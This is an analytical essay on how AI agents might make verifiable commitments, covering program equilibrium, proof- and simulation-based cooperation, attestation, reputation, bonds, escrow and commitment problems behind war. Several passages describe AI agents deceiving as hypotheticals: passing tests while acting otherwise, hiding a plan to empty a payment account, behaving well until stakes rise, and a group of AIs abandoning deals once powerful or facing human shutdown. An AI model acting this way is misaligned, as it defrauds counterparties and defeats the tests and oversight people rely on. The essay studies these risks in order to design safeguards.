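Programs of this kind can also enforce lopsided deals, so the agents still have to bargain over the terms. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. (Cooperating means giving the cap, and defecting means keeping it.) If Rose always gives and Bill gives 60% of the time, she averages 1.2 and he averages 2.4. Rose will accept this if Bill's program defects against every program except the one he has asked her to submit, because she would get only 1 by submitting a different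 one. Bill could reduce her average to almost 1 by giving slightly more than half the time.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text. If Rose adds a comment or an extra space to her copy, her program runs the same way, but the texts no longer match and both players keep their caps. Bill and Rose can avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, but that is difficult for two companies that write their agents separately. A list of approved programs would help a little, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

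Looking for particular phrases is even worse, because a program can contain a promise to cooperate without acting on it. Filan took part in a tournament where many programs cooperated if they found text in the other program that meant "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which the winner contained the words that other programs were looking for, and defected anyway.

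### Proving what the other program will do

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe in the same paper, gives its cap if it can prove that the other program will give its own, and otherwise keeps it. The proof must be formal, so that a computer can check it line by line. If the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, FairBot can't lose its cap to a program that keeps its own.

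Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this isn't obvious. Each gives only if it can prove that the other gives, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, so the reasoning is circular. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would run out and the programs would defect.

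The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system that can handle basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" for any given sentence X, then it can also prove X.

No consistent system of this kind can prove, for every X, that if X has a proof then X is true, even though this condition sounds trivial. If a system could, it could prove the condition for "1 = 2", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 1 = 2.

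Let X be the statement "both FairBots give". If X has a proof, both programs will find it and give, which makes X true. The proof system can prove this implication from their code, so by Löb's theorem X has a proof. Both FairBots therefore find a proof of X and give.

Critch and colleagues sketch why the theorem holds in this case. Logicians have a standard way to construct a sentence that refers to itself, and the useful one here is S: "if S has a proof, then both programs give". The argument has four steps:

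1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove what S states, and by checking the proof of S it can also prove that S has one. Putting these together, it can prove that both programs give.
2. The programs find that proof, so both of them give.
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish that if S has a proof, both programs give. This is exactly what S states, so they amount to a proof of S.
4. Since S has a proof, both programs give.

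A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch proved in 2019 that the result still holds if each program considers only proofs up to a certain length, provided both limits are high enough. The limits don't have to be equal, and the programs can be written in different languages. Trying every string of symbols in alphabetical order would take far too long, but the programs could start with a known proof of mutual cooperation and finish in a fraction of a second.

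The outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. Two programs that each give unless they can prove that the other will keep will both keep, even though their rule sounds friendlier. If there is a proof that they both keep, each will find it and keep, so Löb's theorem here guarantees the bad outcome. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider adopting something like FairBot's rule, so that knowing more about each other leads them to cooperate.

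FairBot gives its cap even to a program that gives to everyone, though keeping it would earn 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot, another program by Barasz and colleagues, gives only if it can also prove that the other program keeps its cap against an opponent that always keeps. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but keeps its cap when it meets a program that gives to everyone.

Whether it is wise to exploit a program that always gives depends on who wrote it. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that an author might choose at random between submitting such a program and submitting one that checks how its opponent treats programs that always give. An agent that exploits the first kind could then lose out to the second.

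### Simulating the other program

Proofs about a large or messy program can be very hard to find, and it may be easier to run the program and see what it does. Bill's program can run Rose's, with his own as the opponent, and copy the result. But if Rose's program uses the same method, it will run Bill's, which will run Rose's again, and neither will ever finish.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gets out of this loop with a program that gives straight away with some small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and does whatever that program does.

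Suppose Bill and Rose both submit this program. Each copy has a 5% chance of stopping at once, so the chain of nested simulations is certain to end eventually. It is 19 simulations deep on average, and the chance that it goes beyond 100 is about 0.6%. The innermost copy gives without running a simulation, so the copy running it also gives, and so on outwards until both of the real programs give.

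A program that always keeps its cap can exploit this, getting the other player's cap 5% of the time. But it would still do better by giving, which would get it 2 instead of an average of 1.1. Lowering the probability to 1% would make this exploitation rarer, but the simulations would then be 99 deep on average.

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers what happens when a program that simulates the other program meets one that relies on proofs. The proving program gives if it can prove "if I give, the other program will give". The proof is short, because the simulating program either gives anyway or copies what the proving program does in the simulation. The proving program therefore gives, and so does the simulating program. Two companies could build their agents on different principles and still have them cooperate, as long as each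 agent can read or run the other.

Simulation is harder to use in groups. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that with three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which has to simulate two more, so the simulations can multiply faster than they stop. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, avoids this but can leave a program without enough information to determine whom to punish. If Rose keeps her cap in a simulation run by Bill's program, she may be cheating or punishing a third player for cheating.

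Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations can go, so each program can simulate all the others and still finish. They prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player more than it could get if all the others tried to punish it. Without the shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that programs like CliqueBot can. A newcomer making a deal with a whole group of AIs is therefore better off if they all have access to a source of random numbers that none of them controls.

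### How much of the code the agents need to see

FairBot and CliqueBot both need the other program's complete text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a program can read less than that.

They begin by putting the theory on firmer foundations, writing their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This seems sensible given that 95% of a well-qualified audience can get a basic result wrong. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines.

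The work answers Critch and colleagues' open question of what happens when a wary program meets a friendly one. The wary program defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, and the friendly program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The result is that the wary program defects and the friendly one cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must do opposite things. Since the wary program never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

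Duclaux and colleagues also refute one of the answers that Critch and colleagues gave to an example they had marked as easy. In it, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect" faces one that always cooperates. The first program defects, although it seems clear that it would cooperate. Since its opponent never defects, the statement it tries to prove is equivalent to "I won't cooperate". A proof of that would make the program defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the program defects even though cooperating would not have led the other to defect.

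The main experiment uses a library of eight programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, the wary and friendly provers, and four that decide by simulating how the other program treats various opponents. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Players can choose at random among the programs, and the equilibria fall into three groups:

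| Equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff to each player | Programs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 100% | 2 | Both players choose the wary prover at least a ninth of the time |
| Partial cooperation | 61% (11/18) | 1.5 | The unconditional cooperator and two of the simulators |
| No cooperation | 0% | 0 | Various programs that end up defecting |

Readable code makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful programs become more common, and all of them reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be. If the answer is the opposite of the one assumed, about 96% of populations reach full cooperation. The programs' own proof searches would take impractically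 long to run, so the results come from proving what the programs would do.

To model partial transparency, the researchers replace the other program's text with a list of programs it might be and a probability for each. A program then cooperates if its opponent is likely enough to be one it is designed to cooperate with. The minimum probability it requires is its level of caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

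Suppose programs require a probability of 80%, and their lists reflect how similarly the programs behave. When transparency is 0.47, every equilibrium is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. The change comes at 0.14 if programs require only 50%, and only at complete transparency if they require certainty.

These thresholds mean little outside this library, because nobody can add a new program to it that is designed to look trustworthy. A more general theorem in the paper covers such programs. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, two fixed programs can sustain only the equilibria of the ordinary game, so Bill and Rose would both keep their caps again. A promisee therefore needs information that would look different if the promiser were going to cheat. Rose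 could publish a million lines of code without helping Bill if the line that determines whether she keeps her cap weren't among them.

### Opening code without giving everything away

An agent may have good reasons to keep its code private. Reay compares it to a construction company making a sealed bid for a government contract. A rival that could run a copy of the company's decision-making would know its bid and could underbid it by a dollar. To prevent spying, Reay therefore wants the program that inspects newcomers to run across many computers, with communications that make it hard to locate any part of it.

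Oesterheld gives Filan a similar reason why trading firms don't publish their software. One firm's gain is usually another's loss, so a firm doesn't benefit from letting competitors see how its programs work. The builder of the weather service has the same problem, because code that would convince the promisee that the forecasts are good might also let the promisee set up its own weather service.

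*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes a way to share secrets selectively. In its example, one country offers to divide a disputed territory with another, and they go to war if the second country refuses. The first country doesn't know how strong the other's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it will offer a small share, which a country with a strong army will reject. They then fight a war that harms both, even though both would have been better off with some division of the territory.

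The second country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more than that from an attack on the wrong one, so it won't attack if it has to guess. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. The second country therefore turns the inspectors away, and the war goes ahead.

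Suppose instead that the second country can use a program that reveals its secrets only if the other side's program is bound to accept a fair division and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, it punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents using such programs can reach any achievable outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off, on average, as it would be if the others punished it and kept their secrets from it. Their basic construction checks for exact programs, as CliqueBot does, but they also give a more robust version based on Oesterheld's simulations.

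In principle this answers Reay's worry, because only agents that can't misuse the code get to read it. But the restriction has to cover everything a reader might do with what it learns. A rival that promises not to undercut the construction company on this contract could still use its knowledge on the next one or sell it to somebody else. DiGiovanni and Clifton also assume that agents can hide facts about themselves but can't fake them, and they acknowledge that current systems don't have the abilities their theory requires.

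### From short programs to real agents

Most of today's AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Cooper and colleagues think it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large network will do. FairBot defects whenever it fails to find a proof that the other agent will cooperate, even if that agent would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see some merit in this rule because it rewards agents for being easy to check, but few of today's agents would be easy enough to check to benefit.

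The theory doesn't require certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. Two such programs will both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, or at least 90% if *q* is 95%. However, proving that a network is 95% likely to cooperate may be no easier than proving that it certainly will. Filan thinks of the proofs as standing in for well-founded beliefs and hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for those too, but doesn't know whether it does.

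Simulation looks more practical, because an agent can run a network without understanding it. But the promisee would need a copy of the network and of the promiser's instructions, memory and tools, any of which could change how the promiser behaves. The promiser must also be unable to tell a simulation from a real decision. Duclaux and colleagues note that if one side knows the other only through tests, the other can behave well on every test input and do as it likes otherwise. The weather service will make its real decision in a year, with a year's profit in its account, and those conditions may be hard to imitate convincingly today.

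Leskelä doubts that making agents easier to interpret will be enough. One agent might understand another's reasoning in general and still be unable to verify what it will do in a particular negotiation. An agent could also secretly change something in its surroundings and then rebuild itself to be perfectly readable. For example, the weather-service builder could set up a second program to empty the account just before the payment is due, then show the promisee a copy of its own code that contains no sign of the plan.

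Agents that can't check each other might rely on a third party that can. Leskelä imagines them jointly building an overseer with far more computing power than any of them has, so that none can secretly bias it. The overseer would only assess whether promises were sincere, and the agents would decide how to respond. Building it would take a lot of resources, and even a large advantage in computing power may not be enough. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, but after years of effort they still don't have a good understanding of a worm with 302 neurons.

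Agents could also pass trust along a chain, which would take less work. If agent A can check agent B because they share many components, and B can vouch for agent C because they have a long history together, then A and C can make deals through B. Each link adds risk, though. If both links are 90% reliable and fail independently, A can be only 81% confident that both hold.

The promiser may be able to avoid much of this trouble by putting the promise in a small, separate program. The weather-service builder might be a huge and inscrutable network, but the program that receives customers' payments and passes on a share could be 20 lines long. A language model could easily write such a program, and the promisee could read it, prove things about it and run it as many times as it liked. Leskelä warns that even with a simple mechanism, a clever agent can still arrange its surroundings so that it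 can defect. For example, the builder might ask its customers to pay into a different account.

### Checking that the code shown is the code that runs

The builder could also publish an honest program and run a different one. Hardware attestation can detect this. When a computer loads a program, a protected part of its chip calculates a checksum of the program and signs the checksum with a secret key installed by the chip's manufacturer. The promisee checks that the signature is genuine and that the checksum matches the code it has read.

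If everything matches, the promisee knows that a genuine chip loaded that code, provided the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the key. Key extraction is a concern because the promiser may own the computer, which would give it both a motive to attack the chip and plenty of time to do so unobserved.

Attestation could make something like CliqueBot workable for neural networks, since two agents could confirm that they are running the same model without understanding how it works. But it would be fragile in the same way, because any update to either model would change its checksum. The check would also have to cover the agents' instructions and tools. It would show only what was running at the time, so the promisee would want another check when the payment is due, in case the promiser has changed its code since.

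Cryptography can be used instead, without having to trust a chip. The promiser publishes a checksum of its model, then sends each answer with a mathematical proof that the model with that checksum produced it. The proof can be designed to reveal nothing else about the model, which would suit an agent with secrets to protect. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, and the proof shows only which model produced an answer, so the promisee still can't tell what the model will do later.

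Reay's evidence trail, which includes films of people starting up the shared environment, is meant to solve the same problem for a whole network of computers. Its weak point may be the later random inspections. If the group has altered the code on 5% of its computers, an inspector who checks 50 at random has about an 8% chance of missing the change. If the group has altered only one computer out of 1,000, the chance of missing it is 95%, and one might be enough if that computer determines who gets paid.

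### The value of a promise that the code will keep

Even if the weather-service builder proves that its code will pay out a tenth of the profit, the recipient still has to forecast the profit, and reading the payment code won't help with that.

Proof that a debtor will pay can add little to the value of its promise. The newcomer that was offered 100 units by a group of AIs valued the promise at 59, after allowing for default, later deals and the chance that humans would shut the group down. Proof that the group would pay whatever it owed unless it was shut down would raise that value only to about 66.

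The newcomer would gain more from a proof that the code also prevents the group from making any later deal that reduces the newcomer's share. The promise would then be worth 85 units. The remaining 15 depend on whether humans shut the group down, which the newcomer can't find out by reading the group's code.

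## Making it pay to keep a promise: repetition, reputation, contracts and collateral

A promisee that can't read the promiser's code can still consider what the promiser would lose by cheating. Once Rose holds both caps, she gains 1 by breaking her word, because she ends up with 3 instead of 2. Bill can rely on her if he has good reason to think she would lose more than that by cheating. There are several ways to increase that loss, and each works only under a condition that Bill can try to check.

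### Repeated dealings

Suppose Bill and Rose play the cap game repeatedly. They choose at the same time, and after each round there is a chance *d* of another. Both follow the rule of giving until either of them keeps, and then keeping forever. If Rose sticks to the rule, she gets 2 in every round. If she cheats, she gets 3 in that round and 1 in every round after it.

The game lasts 1/(1 − *d*) rounds on average, so sticking to the rule is worth 2/(1 − *d*), and cheating at once is worth 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* shows that Rose has no reason to cheat if

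2 ≥ 3(1 − *d*) + *d* = 3 − 2*d*

which means that *d* must be at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. The top of the fraction is what she gains by cheating once. The bottom is the difference between cheating a partner who trusts her and dealing with one who no longer does.

Since Rose makes the choice, *d* must be her estimate of the chance of another round. If she is an AI agent whose owner will retire her on Friday, she has no reason to give on Friday. If Bill knows this, he won't give on Friday either, so neither has anything to lose by cheating on Thursday. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Bill should therefore find out whether their dealings have a fixed end.

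The rule is also harsh, because one mistake ends the exchange for good. Under a milder rule, both players would keep their caps for a few rounds after a lapse and then start again. If *d* is 0.8, a cheat loses 0.8 on average from one round of this, which is too little to deter her, but two rounds raise the loss to 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is enough. The milder rule works only if the players expect a longer relationship than the harsh rule requires. For example, if *d* is exactly one half, only endless punishment deters cheating.

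### Reputation

The builder of the weather service and the agent with the spare processor hours may do business only once. The builder could still lose a lot by cheating if other agents heard about it.

Suppose Rose meets a new partner in each round, and a share *v* of partners can see her record. Those who see that she has cheated keep their caps, and the others give. If she cheats every time, she averages 3 − 2*v* in later rounds instead of 1, and the condition for honesty becomes *v* × *d* ≥ 1/2. With *d* at 0.8, at least 62.5% of her future partners must be able to see her record and be willing to act on it.

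*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that reputation depends on persistent identity, since agents could otherwise escape a bad record by taking a new identity. In this example, a new identity has to cost at least 1. If it costs less, Rose can cheat under a new name in every round and still earn more than the 2 she would get by being honest. Honest newcomers also have to pay, but they recover a fee of 1 in their first successful exchange.

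What the record should contain is less obvious. Suppose it shows that Rose once kept her cap when she dealt with Charlie. She may have cheated him or refused to give to a known cheat. If her next partner can't see Charlie's past, he may punish her for punishing Charlie. Rose then has a reason to give to cheats to protect her record, which makes cheating safer.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of getting language models to cooperate, describes a rule that solves this. Everyone starts in good standing, and an agent loses it only by failing to cooperate with partners who are all in good standing. To apply the rule to Rose, her partner has to know Charlie's standing, which depends on the standing of the people he dealt with, and so on. Without those longer records, agents can still have reason to cooperate, but only because of threats that perhaps nobody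 would want to carry out. People still seem to judge one another by simpler records. However detailed the records are, everyone who later meets Rose or Charlie has to decide which of them was at fault.

### Collateral

Rose can also leave something valuable with a friend as a bond before Bill hands over his cap. If she breaks her promise, she gains 1 but has a chance *q* of forfeiting the bond, which is worth *B*. Her average loss is *q* × *B*, so the bond deters her if *q* × *B* is greater than 1. If the friend would detect only half of all broken promises, *q* is 0.5 and the bond must be worth more than 2.

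Bill can see the size of the bond, but *q* is harder to estimate because it depends on how well the friend can establish what happened. The friend may also take the bond by mistake when Rose has been honest. If that happens 10% of the time, honesty saves her only 40% of the bond on average, so the bond must be worth more than 2.5. Even if she is honest, Rose would then lose at least 0.25 on average, a quarter of what she gains from the exchange.

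Bonds and repetition can work together. If each round has a one in three chance of being followed by another, Rose expects half a round more on average, so she loses 0.5 if Bill stops trusting her. As long as Bill would notice the cheating even when the friend didn't, the bond only has to offset the remaining 0.5 of her gain from cheating, so any bond above 1 is enough.

Bonds are expensive for promisers with large debts. If the weather-service builder will owe 200 hours and has a 50% chance of getting away with not paying, its bond must be worth more than 400 hours. It would need somebody else to post the bond, such as an underwriter, who would want a fee.

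The same bond can also back too many promises, which is another case of dilution. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a safeguard against this for agents that change other companies' databases and cloud services. The agent's operator locks a bond in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and that neither side can alter alone. The agent may begin a new action only if the bond covers the most it could owe for that action plus all open claims. If the bond is 100 and open claims could reach 70, the agent can't start an action for which it might owe 40.

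The collateral system excludes harms that nobody can cap in advance or repair, such as leaked data and irreversible transfers, so it is poorly suited to backing a promise to keep a secret. For the harms it covers, the system cut uncompensated losses by about 50 percentage points in a simulated database, compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow service run by one company did just as well, so the system's blockchain is useful only to parties that don't trust any company to hold the money.

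### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party with a published plan that makes decisions for players who delegate to it. Suppose the plan is to give both caps if Bill and Rose both delegate, and to keep the cap for a player who delegates alone. Bill then never does worse by delegating than by keeping his cap himself, and if Rose delegates too, he gets 2 instead of 1. He needs to check that the mediator will follow the plan, but he needn't know anything about Rose's character.

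In a contract, the players agree to payments that depend on what they do. Let each player who gives a cap collect 1.5 from the other. If both give, the payments cancel out. The cap game becomes:

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Bill keeps** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by giving, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would have this effect if somebody can enforce it and the players can afford it.

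Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all give players a reason to keep their promises in a much wider range of games. If some combination of choices would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium does, a suitable mediator or contract lets them get those better payoffs without anyone having a reason to deviate at any point, even after somebody has cheated. The same holds for repetition, and for reputation with full records, if the chance of another round is high enough. In each proof, the players aim for the better outcome and fall back on the original equilibrium if anyone deviates.

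The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract on offer. If Rose expects Bill to turn down every contract, she loses nothing by turning them down herself. So the promisee can't conclude that others will cooperate just because one of these devices is available. The four devices also differed widely in effectiveness when Tewolde and colleagues tried them on language models.

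This is less of a problem for contracts than for repetition. Once Bill and Rose have both signed the contract in the table, each should give regardless of what they expect from the other. The only doubt is whether both will sign, and Bill can see that before he risks his cap. With repetition, he has to wonder in every round whether Rose still expects him to give.

### Why both sides should have to agree

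A contract in which Bill promises to pay Rose may still need her acceptance. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that binding offers can fail badly if each player makes them without the other's agreement. In one example, two players can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and the second adds 3. Both get 2 if they both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player loses 1 and the other gains 4.

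The players could solve this by promising to pay each other 2 for contributing. But neither would want to make that promise if the other had already made it. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, gives a simple way to do better. One player refuses all payments and offers the other 1.5 to contribute alone. The other would get −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which is better than nothing, so it contributes. The player who made the offer gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 instead of 2, while their total falls from 4 to 3. Since either player can do this, no pair of separate offers that gets both to contribute is stable. (Even without a right to refuse, a player can cancel an unwanted payment by promising to hand it back.)

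Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, let either player cancel all the offers before the game begins. The players can then plan to accept the two payments of 2, and to cancel and contribute nothing if anyone offers something else, so a greedy offer earns its maker 0.

This plan is an equilibrium, though a slightly strange one. The player who receives the greedy offer would rather have 0.5 than 0. It votes to cancel only because it expects the other player to vote against its own greedy offer too, so that the recipient's vote makes no difference. The right to refuse makes a fair deal possible, but a promisee with no better alternative may still accept a bad one.

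Geffner and colleagues think that a right to cancel other people's binding promises will often be unrealistic, so they also propose making promises in small steps. In one example, a joint project would bring one player 10 and cost the other 3. The first player promises to pay the second 1 if the project goes ahead, then raises the promise by 1 at a time until it reaches 6, which leaves the first player with 4 and the second with 3. If either player departs from the schedule, both stop and abandon the project. Because each step is small, abandoning the project remains an equilibrium throughout, which keeps the threat credible. Countries that don't trust each other can disarm gradually for much the same reason.

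### Escrow and the problem of reporting

A promiser that already has the money can put it in escrow. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to do this on the Ethereum blockchain. A client and a provider agree on a price, and the client locks that amount in a smart contract. The provider does the job and submits a reference to the finished work. An evaluator the client named at the start then either marks the job as complete, which releases the money to the provider, or rejects it, which returns the money to the client. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

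The provider can see that the money is there and that the client can't simply take it back once the work is submitted. But the standard lets the client be the evaluator. Such a client could reject good work, or do nothing until the deadline and collect the refund. The provider should check who the evaluator is before starting work.

An independent evaluator is better, but it can make mistakes or take bribes, and the code will act on its report even if the report is false. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, point out that a perfectly credible commitment can still go wrong if its inputs don't reflect the true state of the world. They also warn that intermediaries may exploit what they learn. On blockchains, for example, whoever orders the transactions can see a large pending trade and insert their own just before it.

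Bindschaedler and colleagues rank evidence by who vouches for it. The best evidence can be checked by anyone against public data, and the next best is a record signed by an outside company, such as the one that hosts the database. Either kind can settle a claim without a judge. A record signed only by the operator's own software goes to arbitration, because the operator could have faked it.

Even well-documented claims are accepted only if nobody objects within a set period. An objector must post a bond, which is lost if the objection is wrong. If the objection is right, the objector wins the claimant's bond. Suppose both bonds are 100 and checking a claim costs 10. If *p* is the chance that the claim is false, the expected profit from objecting is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) − 10, which is positive only if *p* is above 55%. If the bonds are only 10, objecting can't make a profit even when the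 claim is certainly false. Small frauds may therefore succeed because nobody can profit from checking.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement in which the agent doing the work posts a stake beforehand and a client who objects must match it. Panels of human experts or AI agents settle the disputes that software can't. Errors found after the deadline still lower the agent's reputation, so it has some reason to fix them even when it can no longer lose its stake.

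In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) try to do without a human or AI evaluator wherever a computer can check the terms. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may spend up to 2,000 euros and can book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The family puts the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow.

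With every action, the agency's agent has to send a formal proof that the action keeps to the terms. A program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. When the agent can prove that the hotels are booked and the visa granted, the program releases the fee without asking the family. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

No formula can rate a hotel, so both sides agree beforehand on an AI model and a prompt to do it. The model's first answer is final. If the model gives a 5 to a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the agency's agent can't raise the score by asking again.

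This removes much of the need to trust the agent, but the proofs cover only what the system's records contain. If a forged message from the consulate gets into those records, the program could pay for a visa that doesn't exist. The promise of a tenth of the weather service's profit has a similar weakness, because its value depends on what the builder reports as profit. The promisee would be safer with a tenth of the service's sales, measured by the company that handles its customers' payments.

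### Other ways to back a promise, and what they cost

Leskelä surveys several more ambitious arrangements, including a powerful overseer that would judge whether agents' promises are sincere. She thinks agents might more readily accept an overseer that only verifies promises than one that punishes those who break them. AI companies could also set up the overseer without waiting for the agents to do it.

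The overseer would have to keep growing as the agents became more capable. The agents would pay for it only if it enabled deals worth more than it cost, and Leskelä isn't sure there would be enough such deals. She suggests that the agents might need it only until they have made their most valuable commitments.

Chains of agents that vouch for one another would cost less to set up. Agents in the middle could charge for connecting others, and game theorists have formulas for calculating their share of the gains. But the links depend mostly on circumstance, and new ones may be hard to create where they are needed.

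Simple automatic mechanisms are even cheaper and are easy to understand. Leskelä's examples include nuclear systems designed to retaliate with very little human involvement. But these mechanisms are inflexible, and unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches. A simple mechanism can carry out a threat but may not be able to express the terms of a complicated trade.

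With most other mechanisms, promises have an advantage over threats because the recipient of a promise wants the deal and will often help verify it. The target of a threat has no such reason to help and may prefer not to hear the threat.

A promiser can also appoint a delegate with different goals. A manager whose only job is to keep a company in the market will fight off a new competitor even when the owner would rather give way. Similarly, the weather-service builder could have its payments handled by an agent that cares only about paying debts. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that this should be easier with AI than with people, because owners have more freedom to choose an AI's preferences. They worry that owners will compete to send ever tougher negotiators until the gains from trade disappear.

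Leskelä objects that the promisee has to verify the delegate's goals, which may be no easier than verifying the builder's. The promisee would also want to know that the builder can't overrule or replace its delegate. She suggests training a delegate for one particular negotiation and letting the other side watch the training, though keeping the deal might still require a more capable agent.

### When the stakes rise

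Leskelä doubts that repetition can build trust, because if the stakes grow over time, most agents will prefer to be honest while they are low, whatever the agents intend to do later.

The cap game shows why. With a 0.8 chance of another round each time, Rose expects four more rounds, and Bill's trust is worth 1 to her in each. The prospect of losing that trust deters her from cheating for a gain of up to 4, but not for a gain of 10, however long she has been honest. A fixed bond has the same limitation. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that systems relying on monitoring and penalties work poorly when a few outcomes have extreme payoffs, and they cite a $20 million loss from an exploit of lopsided payoffs.

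A dishonest agent that expects a big opportunity has good reason to behave well until it arrives. Suppose Bill thinks there is a 60% chance that Rose will be honest when a lot is at stake. If both honest and dishonest agents would keep small promises, watching her keep a hundred of them should not change his estimate. Her record is evidence only of how she handles temptations no larger than those she has already resisted.

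Future dealings may also become less likely just as the temptation to break a promise grows. Leskelä notes that in a contest for expansion, very high stakes can include the chance to wipe out the other players, and an agent that expects to do that has no use for their trust.

A promisee can limit the temptation by keeping each exchange small. The agent with 80 spare processor hours could lend 10 at a time and wait for a payment before lending more, so the builder would never gain much by disappearing. But the builder can't pay until its service is running, and that may take all 80 hours.

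## What happens to a promise when power, goals or owners change

Lending processor time 10 hours at a time barely helps a promisee whose reward is due years from now. By then the promiser may be much stronger than the promisee, its developer may have retrained it, or its owner may have switched it off. Reay's group expects to stop making deals once it is strong enough not to need them. A newcomer that helped in return for future paperclips will then have nothing left to bargain with.

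### A promiser that expects to grow

Political scientists have studied this problem to explain why countries go to war. Because war destroys things, some peaceful division would always give each side more than it can expect from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that the two sides may still fail to agree on one if either is growing stronger. The growing side can promise not to use its later strength to demand more, but nobody can hold it to that promise.

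Suppose Reay's group and a newcomer share a data centre that will produce 100 units of computing a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the fight permanently destroys 20% of the output. The group has a 30% chance of winning this year and an 80% chance from next year on. On average, fighting gets them:

| | Group | Newcomer | Lost in the fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fight this year (1,000 units left)** | 240 | 560 | 200 |
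| **Fight next year (900 units left)** | 576 | 144 | 180 |

This year, both would prefer a deal that gives the group 40 units a year and the newcomer 60 to fighting. But from next year the group can get 576 by fighting, so it won't accept less than that out of the remaining 900. This leaves the newcomer at most 324. Even if the group also hands over all of this year's 100, the newcomer gets only 424. Fighting now is worth 560 to the newcomer, so it fights.

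*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general condition. Bargaining breaks down if, from one period to the next, the amount the growing side can secure by fighting rises by more than peace would save the two sides. In the example, that amount rises by 336 and peace saves 200, so bargaining breaks down. If the group's chance of winning rose only to 60%, it could secure 432 next year. The newcomer could then get up to 568 from a deal, just enough to keep the newcomer from fighting.

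The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the group's chance of winning rose by ten points a year until it reached 80%, the two sides could make a deal, but the group would have to let the newcomer have about three quarters of the output for the first four years. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI systems to be prone to sudden jumps in power, because some abilities appear abruptly as models get bigger and because AI can speed up AI research. He writes about conflict between AIs and humans, but two AIs whose power grows at different rates would have the same problem.

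In Fearon's model, the weakening side fights because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Neither side needs to be greedy for this to happen. Both know each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change.

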